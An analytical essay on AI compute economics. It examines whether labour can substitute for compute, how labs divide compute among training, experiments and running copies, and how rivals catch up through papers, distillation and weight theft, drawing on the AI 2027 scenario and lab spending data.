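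When Davidson posted *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the Alignment Forum, a reader pointed out that the formula depends on an arbitrary starting point. The reader imagined a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of a normal employee's speed. If Bob set *C* and *L* to 1 for his world, he would conclude that billions of superintelligences could beat him by only the same modest factor. Yet today's laboratories must already be far ahead of Bob. The formula works as a limit on future progress only if labour and compute happen to be balanced now, and the reader saw no reason to expect that, given that compute has been growing much faster than labour.

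### The attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They examined how much more compute per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

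The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. The second was made on the assumption that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so it measured a laboratory's compute by how many of those experiments it could run instead of by its number of chips. That elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

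The results differ because, relative to wages, a unit of computation became much cheaper while an experiment nearly as large as the biggest training runs became more expensive. The price of these experiments rose because the biggest runs grew so quickly. Companies bought far more computation, and they also kept paying for these experiments.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error would cancel out, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results would be distorted. The second is especially vulnerable because the test is supposed to measure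 the relationship between two inputs, and one of them, the number of large experiments each company could run, is calculated from the assumed ratio.

The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

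Davidson had already responded to the point about large experiments. Over the past ten years, he argued, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer experiments close to the largest size than it used to. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it hasn't. But he conceded in a reply on LessWrong that another objection to the simple formula, one he found compelling, was weaker if the scarce input was large experiments rather than compute in general.

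Some later work supports the sceptics. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reported that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. If so, a million AI researchers with little compute would mostly find minor improvements.

### Why a bottleneck would favour the project with more chips

A shortage of compute for experiments would limit an intelligence explosion but favor the project with the most chips. The ceilings in Davidson's table are for a fixed amount of compute, and doubling the compute doubles the ceiling. If both the leader and its rival had more AI researchers than they could use, each would be at its ceiling, and a leader with twice the compute for experiments would do research twice as fast as its rival. In that case *a* is 1.

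If AI labour can easily replace experiments, the number of AI researchers matters most, and they also run on chips. The leader's advantage is again proportional to its compute, except for what it loses to duplicated work. So the unresolved dispute over substitution matters a lot for how fast AI will progress, but much less for how large a lead a bigger share of compute would give once AIs do the research.

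How easily researchers can substitute for compute matters more if a rival has far better researchers and far fewer chips. If substitution is easy, those researchers could make up for the missing chips, but if the elasticity of substitution is near zero, they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### How long the leader keeps gaining ground

Ideas get harder to find, and the leader reaches the hard ones first, so its lead would eventually level off instead of growing indefinitely like the leads in the first table. Cunningham and colleagues assume for their calculations that laboratories' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. At that rate, if the leader always has twice its rival's research effort, the rival reaches any given level of effort about seven and a half months after the leader. With diminishing returns,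 the rival's algorithms will eventually trail the leader's by about the same amount of time, however long the race lasts. A leader with five times the effort would settle about a year and a half ahead.

AI that improves AI could remove this limit. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. The index measures AI ability by combining results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart on it.

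Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to nothing in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below 15%. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

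Above the threshold, the leader's advantage in ability could keep growing, so even a small difference in speed would matter if it let one project reach the threshold first. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with fairly similar technical skill could then end up with very different amounts of power.

### When better algorithms outweigh more chips

DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute, a puzzle that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses to show how much software matters. A project can make up for missing chips in training by using each one better, because the ability of the finished model depends roughly on the product of the two:

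effective training compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a project with half its rival's training compute can match the rival if its algorithms are seven and a half months ahead. A project with a fifth of the compute needs a lead of a year and a half. Some recent estimates put progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, the first project would need a lead of less than four months and the second about eight months.

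That exchange rate may understate the disadvantage of having fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements help only a project with enough compute to use them. But the difference could also exist because researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute while compute was growing quickly. A project that couldn't get more chips might find some.

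A small project's best hope has been to come up with better ideas than rivals with more compute. A gifted researcher may prefer to work there, or its staff may get lucky. That advantage weakens once AIs do the research on both sides, because the project with more chips then has more researchers too. In the scenario AI 2027, China has excellent human researchers but is already falling behind on algorithms in mid-2026, because its shortage of compute has left it with weaker AIs.

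Better algorithms still give a project some advantage. If a rival's algorithms let it run each AI researcher on half as many chips, it can run as many researchers as a leader with twice the compute. A project that enters the period of automation with much better algorithms therefore has a larger workforce than its share of chips would suggest, and it can use that workforce to find the next improvement.

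### Which values of *a* make share decisive

The speedup from extra compute can be compared with the speedup from a better AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's research in January 2027 goes twice as fast with the latest version of Agent-1 as it would without AI, and three times as fast with Agent-2. Moving from Agent-1 to Agent-2 therefore makes research 1.5 times as fast. A project with twice its rival's compute gets a larger speedup than this from its extra chips only if the exponent *a* is above 0.58. With five times the compute, *a* must be above 0.25.

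| *a* | What a larger share does for research speed |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.6 | Decisive: even twice the compute outweighs a rival's AI that is one generation better |
| About 0.25 to 0.6 | Depends on the ratio: five times the compute outweighs a better generation, but twice the compute doesn't |
| Below about 0.25 | Minor: a better generation of AI outweighs even five times the compute |

The estimates from laboratories' budgets, 0.47 to 0.67, mostly fall in the middle row. If AIs did all the research, *a* would be 0.7 after the post's allowance for duplication, and a project's share of compute would be decisive.

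But that allowance is for human researchers, and nobody knows whether it is right for AIs. People in a growing company bring different training and hunches, while ten thousand copies of one model may mostly have the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars on AI labour and computing. Human contributors' returns fell much less. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task that people had already worked on extensively. If returns diminish in the same way in large AI research projects, *a* could be close to zero, and a project with half of the world's chips might do research hardly any faster than one with a tenth.

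## Whether training, experiments or running copies needs the compute most

A project that gains a larger share of the world's compute still has to divide it among training models, running experiments and running copies of its AIs. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiment or train the next model at the same time. The best division changes as AIs take over more of the work, so the same share of compute can be worth more at one stage than at another.

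### AI 2027's budget for the leading company

Dean divides the leading company's compute into six uses. The last two columns show his percentages multiplied by the company's average fleet, which is 250,000 H100e in 2024 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027.

| Use | Share, 2024 | Share, late 2027 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3 million |
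| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3.3 million |
| Experiments | 4% | 35% | 10,000 | 5.3 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 2,500 | 900,000 |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 83,000 | 2 million |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 600,000 |

The fleet grows sixtyfold, so the number of chips serving customers rises 24-fold even though their share of the fleet falls. The number running experiments rises more than 500-fold.

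The training share halves because Dean expects the company to finish its last huge model before 2027 and then spend the year improving it. In 2024, about 60% of training compute went to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The rest went to post-training, in which it practises reasoning and longer tasks. Dean expects pre-training to take only 5% by late 2027. Synthetic data, which models produce for other models to learn from, supports this post-training. Its share rises to 27% in early 2027 before falling back to 22%.

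Experiments gain most because AIs now do the research labour and propose experiments faster than the company can run them. For the same reason, the share for running AI researchers stops at 6%. Dean thinks a larger share would take chips from experiments to add labour the company already has plenty of. The 2024 share was 1%, which covered little more than employees trying out new models, perhaps 16 minutes of output per person per day.

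Customers' share of compute falls because the company delays releasing its best models, which are worth more to it as researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* similarly argues that companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion would "rather spend those resources exploding faster".

Dean calls this budget "a best guess not an informed forecast", and parts of it are rough. For example, his rule for monitoring is to add the shares for customers and AI researchers and divide by 20, which gives 1% for late 2027, but his table has 4%. He labels his next calculation, of how many AI workers the company can run, as better informed, but it starts from the 6%, so it can't be more reliable than that guess.

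### How many AI workers 6% of the compute can run

To produce one token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, along with a record of what the AI has read and written so far. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read this data, usually limits an AI worker's speed more than the chip's processing power does, so Dean switches from processing power to bandwidth for this calculation.

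He assumes that by 2027 the company has designed its own large chip for running models. Each chip has the processing power of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200, or 720 terabytes (TB) per second, with 17.8 TB of memory. The calculation for the first quarter of 2027 goes as follows.

1. **Count the chips.** The company has 7 million H100e. Six percent of that is about 400,000 H100e, or 4,000 of the new chips.
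2. **Load the model.** It has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte each, they fill 5 TB.
3. **Fit in the copies.** After a small reserve, each chip has 11 TB left for records. Dean gives each copy a record of 20,000 tokens and finds room for 440 copies, which works out at 25 gigabytes (GB) each.
4. **Find the speed.** For all 440 copies to produce one token, the chip reads 5 + 11 = 16 TB. It can do that 45 times a second.

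The 4,000 chips could therefore run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens a second each, or far fewer copies much faster. If each group of ten chips shared one model and served only ten copies, it would read about 5.3 TB per token at a combined 7,200 TB per second. Each copy would then produce about 1,350 tokens a second, but the company would have only 4,000 copies. With 440 times fewer copies, each running 30 times faster, total output would fall about fifteenfold.

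Dean chose a point in between, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. His figures fit a setup where four chips share a model and serve 300 copies. The chips read 5 TB of model and 7.5 TB of records at 2,880 TB per second, which gives 230 tokens a second. He guessed that a company would value speed and the number of copies about equally in 2027, then favour speed in 2028 as extra copies became less useful.

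25 GB is an optimistic size for the record unless the model compresses it. The usual method stores two lists of 50,000 numbers for every token in each of the model's 250 layers. At half a byte per number, the record would take up 250 GB, ten times as much, and 300 such records wouldn't fit on four chips. Many current models compress their records, so Dean may have assumed compression without mentioning it.

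His supplement gives three different numbers of copies, which belong to different dates.

| Copies | Date | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | First quarter of 2027 | 400,000 H100e, 10 trillion parameters, 230 tokens a second |
| 600,000 | Last quarter of 2027 | About 1 million H100e, 2 trillion parameters, 430 tokens a second |
| 1 million | End of 2027 | 6% of the company's compute, 500 words a second (50 times human speed) |

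Dean also gives an average of 300,000 copies for the whole of 2027, at about 20 times human speed, although his quarterly figures average 450,000. The story has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 50 times human speed in September, while the supplement has 500,000 slower copies in that quarter, which would do roughly the same amount of work.

The figure of a million copies is harder to reconcile with the figure of 600,000. A million copies at 500 words a second would produce nearly twice as much text as 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, even if every token were a whole word. The company's compute at the end of December is only a third above its average for the quarter, so the rest of the gain would have to come from a more efficient model.

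### What laboratories have actually spent

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Running models for users therefore made up 26% of this spending, not far from Dean's 33%. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and on a guess that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years in its accounts.

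Epoch AI and Dean disagree sharply about how the research budget is divided. Epoch AI puts the final training runs of released models at about $500 million, or 7% of all OpenAI's compute spending, while Dean gave training 40%. They differ partly because Epoch leaves out trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. But even if synthetic data took a fifth of the total, as Dean thought, 46% would remain for experiments and unreleased models, and Dean allowed only 4% for experiments. He forecast that the share for experiments would rise to 35% by late 2027, but most of that rise may have happened before his forecast began.

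Two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI show the same pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings. Final runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with 10% at OpenAI. Measuring by spending overstates how much calculation goes into experiments, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run.

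The compute used for the final training run can fall from one model to the next while the compute used for research rises. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

The share of compute that goes to customers varies a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, whereas Dean had expected 30%. OpenAI's accounts also suggest a share close to half. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, by Jacobs, puts the company's cost of revenue at $7.5 billion. If all of that was compute, it was 46% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services.

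OpenAI doesn't expect this to last. It forecast spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Nearly $440 billion of that, about two-thirds, would go to training.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and internal use. Paying customers accounted for at most 27%, down from at most 44% a year earlier, and free users for at most 7%. Over that year, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, and it told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. It still kept most of its compute for itself, which suggests that it values research compute highly.

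None of these accounts separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the rest of the research budget, so they can't be used to check Dean's 6% figure.

### The case for running more copies, or letting them think longer

Three hundred thousand copies running at 20 times human speed do as much thinking as 6 million people. A project with twice as many chips for running models can run twice as many copies, starting the day training ends.

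A project can also use those chips to make each worker better by spending more compute on each task, as "reasoning" models do when they work through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what happens if AI improves mainly in this way. It cites an estimate that ten times as much compute on a task helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

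Progress that depends on more thinking per task makes AI workers scarce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected that the chips used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if the model needs 100 times as much thinking per task to reach that level, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. That would cut the millions of workers to tens of thousands, and the first AIs to match people at a job might cost more than people do.

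If running copies needs the most compute, a project's share of compute would still matter long after training. With an equally good model, a project with half its rival's chips could run half as many AI workers, or the same number thinking for half as long. Even a stolen model would be less useful, because the thief would still need chips to run it.

Ord expects long thinking to help most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and some mathematics, and on tasks that take people a long time. The gains tend to level off after the compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

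### The case for training and experiments

The more copies of a model a project runs, the more it gains from improving that model, because a training run takes the same amount of compute whether the project goes on to run ten copies or a million. If a new model gets 20% more done than the old one, a project with 100 copies gains the equivalent of 20 extra copies, and a project with 600,000 gains the equivalent of 120,000.

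Developers can also train models by having them think at length. Ord describes a cycle in which developers let a model think for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind used this cycle in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The finished system had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing, and 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it didn't search.

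The example supports both sides, since training produced a model that could play at a professional level without searching, but search still added more than 2,000 points to its rating. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the cycle would take language models as far. It might stall early or need a larger model at each step, and when he wrote, no laboratory had shown it working for language models.

The argument for giving experiments the most compute is that researchers get stuck without them. Dean's figures for 2024 imply that OpenAI had about 10 H100s of experiment compute per employee, if it had 1,000 employees. In the budget for late 2027, each AI researcher has about 9 H100e but thinks at least 20 times as fast as a human, so it has perhaps a twentieth as much experiment compute for the amount of thinking a human does in an hour.

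If the company moved another 10% of its chips from experiments to running AI researchers, it would have 1.6 million researchers instead of 600,000, with just over 2 H100e each for experiments. Whether research would then speed up or slow down depends on the elasticity of substitution, for which there is no reliable estimate. Dean's budget assumes it would slow down.

### What runs short at each stage

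While people still do most of the research, training and experiments need the compute most, and running models for customers is mainly a way to pay for it. Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At this stage, the amount of compute a project uses for research is a better guide to its pace than its total compute, although today's customers pay for next year's chips.

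As AIs take over the research, compute for experiments runs short first. Anthropic is trying to reach this stage. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If Dean is right, a few percent of a project's chips are enough to run all the AI researchers it can use, so a comparison of two projects should be based on the compute each has left for experiments.

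Ord's argument could change that conclusion. If AI researchers are good only when they think ten times as long about each problem, 600,000 copies get through as much work as 60,000 did before. Keeping up the original pace would take 60% of the company's chips instead of 6%, and running copies would become the largest use of its compute. So the answer for this stage depends on whether the best AI researchers need little compute to run. Dean assumed they do when he had the model shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027.

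Once AIs are working in the economy and the military, running copies needs the most compute. An AI that keeps one company's accounts and an AI that watches one stretch of coastline don't have to wait for the same experiments, so ten times as many copies can do close to ten times as many jobs. A better model still improves every copy's work. But a project that has put all its compute into research and can run only a few thousand copies has few AIs to deploy, however good they are.

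### Turning customers' chips over to research

In a race, a project that serves many customers can move the compute they use to research. Customers took half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute by no longer serving them. Anthropic could have raised its research compute by about half in early 2026. In Dean's budget for late 2027, only 13% of the fleet is left to move, and giving all of it to experiments would increase their compute by 37%.

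A project that controls its chips can switch them between uses quickly. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", even though it uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that the company also has to book much of its capacity years before it knows what customers will use. If customers use less than it planned for, it can use the spare chips for research.

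Networking limits how much a project can enlarge a training run by converting chips that serve customers. A project can serve customers from many places, but a big training run needs its chips closely linked, usually on one site. In 2024, OpenAI rented compute from at least three suppliers, and Dean thought it unlikely that the company could train one model on more than its largest cluster, which had about 100,000 H100s.

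Scattered chips would have been useful for most other research. They can run AI researchers, write synthetic data and carry out small experiments. They can also do much of post-training, which consists largely of running a model and scoring its attempts. In Dean's budget for late 2027, post-training, synthetic data and AI researchers take 47% of the company's compute, compared with 1% for pre-training. Experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs would still need a large linked cluster.

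The type of chip matters more when a project converts in the other direction, from research to running copies. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the processing power of an H100 but only 2.2 times its bandwidth. Relative to an H100, Dean's specialised chip has twice as much bandwidth as processing power. If the leading company used its whole fleet to run AI workers in late 2027, scaling up from 600,000 copies on 6% of its compute suggests it could run 10 million. But if the other 94% consisted of chips like the B200, the total would be about 4.7 million.

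Some chips are fast but too specialised for this. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, has 5,800 times the bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 GB of its fastest memory. A project would need more than 100 of them to hold one copy of Dean's 5 TB model.

A laboratory can't take chips that its partners run and use them for research instead of serving customers. Epoch AI notes that since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft's own data centres, so OpenAI now gets neither research nor income from that compute.

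Money is the last limit, because a company that lost its customers would still have to pay for its compute. Anthropic owes minimum payments on many of its contracts whether or not it uses the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to cover those deals for about 15 months with no revenue and no other costs. OpenAI's finances are tighter. It expected to take in about $62 billion in 2027 and spend $57 billion more than that, so a year without customers could cost it nearly $120 billion. Either company might manage a race of a few months, but in a longer one it would need new investors or a government to pay for the chips.

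## How fast rivals catch up by copying

A rival can copy some of the leader's work instead of doing it all itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Copying is probably part of the reason. A rival can read published research, hire people who know how the leader works, steal a finished model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is called distillation.

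| Route | What the rival gets | What compute it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Ideas, and proof that they work | Experiments to fill in the details, then a full training run |
| Staff who move | Unpublished methods | Fewer experiments, then a full training run |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Chips to run it, and later to train its successor |
| Distillation | Much of the model's ability | A smaller training run, plus practice by trial and error |

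### Papers and people

When a laboratory announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn that it is possible and can concentrate on reproducing it. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much training compute.

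Even a company that understood a rival's new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would make further progress in the meantime. The company would usually need to run experiments too. MiniMax and Z.ai have still had to run them despite reading other people's papers.

Rivals can learn unpublished methods from a project's staff. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A spy keeps sending these secrets to Beijing until August 2027.

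Researchers also move towards the leader, partly because of pay. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The leader also reads its rivals' papers, as in the toy model of shared ideas. Epoch AI therefore doubts that papers and hiring help companies with little compute much more than they help other companies. If both sides use the same technique, it doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

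### Distillation

Distillation favours the follower, because only the follower has a better model to learn from. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way.

Copying a model by training on its outputs doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might come to 100 billion tokens.

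Smaller copies lose more of the original model's performance. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 84% on the mathematics but only 34% on the science.

Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a rival get close to a leading model's general ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distillation can save far more if the rival wants only one narrow skill. To reason across many kinds of task, a model usually also has to learn from its own attempts, and the rival has to supply the compute for that.

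These guesses imply a rough lag. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate and the rival copies every algorithm at once, then

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective training compute)

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute quadruples, effective training compute grows twelvefold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is then 11 months behind. If distillation lets it train with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise need, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag to a little over four months. This is close to the lag researchers have measured, but the inputs are uncertain enough that the match could be luck.

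### The theft in AI 2027

A rival that steals a model's weights skips the whole training run. In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1 right away, and their spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

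DeepCent now has the same AI as its rival and about half the compute, some 2 million H100e. At first it can't use its chips very efficiently, because they are a mix of types and many are lower quality. Fixing this takes a lot of engineering and testing, which Agent-2 is good at, and within a month or two DeepCent uses its chips almost as well as the American companies do. Meanwhile, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast connections, so that copying Agent-3 out in the same way would take over three months.

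By August, DeepCent is two months behind again and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. Its last spy has told it how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4, but it will have to train its own models from now on.

Stealing OpenBrain's weights eliminated DeepCent's six-month lag, but the difference in compute brought back a third of it within six months, and the rest would follow. In August DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June, and at half OpenBrain's pace it would need four months to reach OpenBrain's current position. If both kept up a steady pace until February 2028, DeepCent would be where OpenBrain had been five months earlier, and it would need ten months to reach OpenBrain's position at that time.

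The scenario assumes the half pace, so it can't prove that compute matters this much. But it does show why a thief would want to steal late in the race, when the leader has less time to pull away again.

### How far behind the copies are

Most measurements compare closed models with "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a rough guide to China's.

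Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, up from three in the years before. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model and finding the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on Epoch's index of general ability. The lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model.

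Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

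AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities. The results also don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6–7 months, so the narrowing that AISI found may not have lasted.

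Developers can also train a model to score highly on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Part of the difference may arise because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and those servers sometimes make the models perform slightly worse. Even so, a lag of four months is probably near the bottom of the plausible range.

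### Models that nobody outside has seen

Release dates can make a rival look closer than it is. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The public sees a lag of four months, but the rival reached that level seven months after the leader.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had presumably had something similar internally for some time before the preview. China looked almost level because the full version of o1 had come out only a month before R1.

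Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and made it available only to selected partners. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) suspects that American laboratories are holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous ones. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, which would make the true lag shorter than the unreleased American models alone suggest.

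The published lags also need care because they measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, whereas a clock-time lead is the time the rival still needs to catch up to the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the rival repeats the leader's progress at the leader's speed. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated both. Kimi K3 was where American models had been 4 to 5 months earlier, but on the trends of the two fastest Chinese laboratories, a Chinese model would not match Mythos Preview until 7 to 12 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The second estimate is much less certain because it extends trend lines into the future and relies on an unofficial score for Mythos Preview.

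In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because none of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published measured hacking.

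### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes how the United States might slow China's copying. In its first scenario, the government stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, and helps American laboratories prevent distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government leaves these routes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

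As evidence that the gaps are real, the paper notes that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. This is legal because export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic also argues that limiting compute would make distillation harder, since a Chinese laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

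It doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but it cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the formula above, an 11-fold gap means a lag of just under 12 months if China copies every algorithm but can't distil. A 24-month lag would require a 144-fold gap in effective compute, so China would have to fall far behind on algorithms too. Anthropic expects America's lead in compute to give it a lead in algorithms as well. But the 11-fold figure compares whole countries, and the gap between the leading American project and a single Chinese national project could be much smaller.

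Anthropic's forecast may still be right, but the company has a commercial interest in these policies, which would hold back competitors that charge far less. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic also wants Congress to declare distillation attacks illegal and the government to promote American AI abroad.

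Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects most strongly to the timetable for AI that outdoes almost all humans at almost everything, which he jokes is "always two years away from being two years away". In January 2025 Amodei expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028.

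He also doubts that a lead in AI models would quickly become a lead in national power. Anthropic claims that an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding found that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a year or two matters less, and chip controls may backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

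Ding has less to say about copying. He lists China's dependence on distillation among the paper's unfounded assumptions, but he mostly replies that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is in no position to complain. One of his readers objected that he hardly considers that AI might improve very quickly by doing its own research. A 12-month lead would matter most in that case, and we can learn little about it from the history of electricity.

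### When copying makes a large share less valuable, and when more

A large share of compute is worth less when the leader's advantage consists of ideas that rivals can get quickly. This is fairly close to the situation in 2026, because companies sell access to most of their good models, researchers change jobs, and people still direct much of the research. Copying also helps more for a rival that needs only one skill. A project that only wanted an AI for breaking into computer networks could distil that ability with much less compute than it would need to match the leader at everything.

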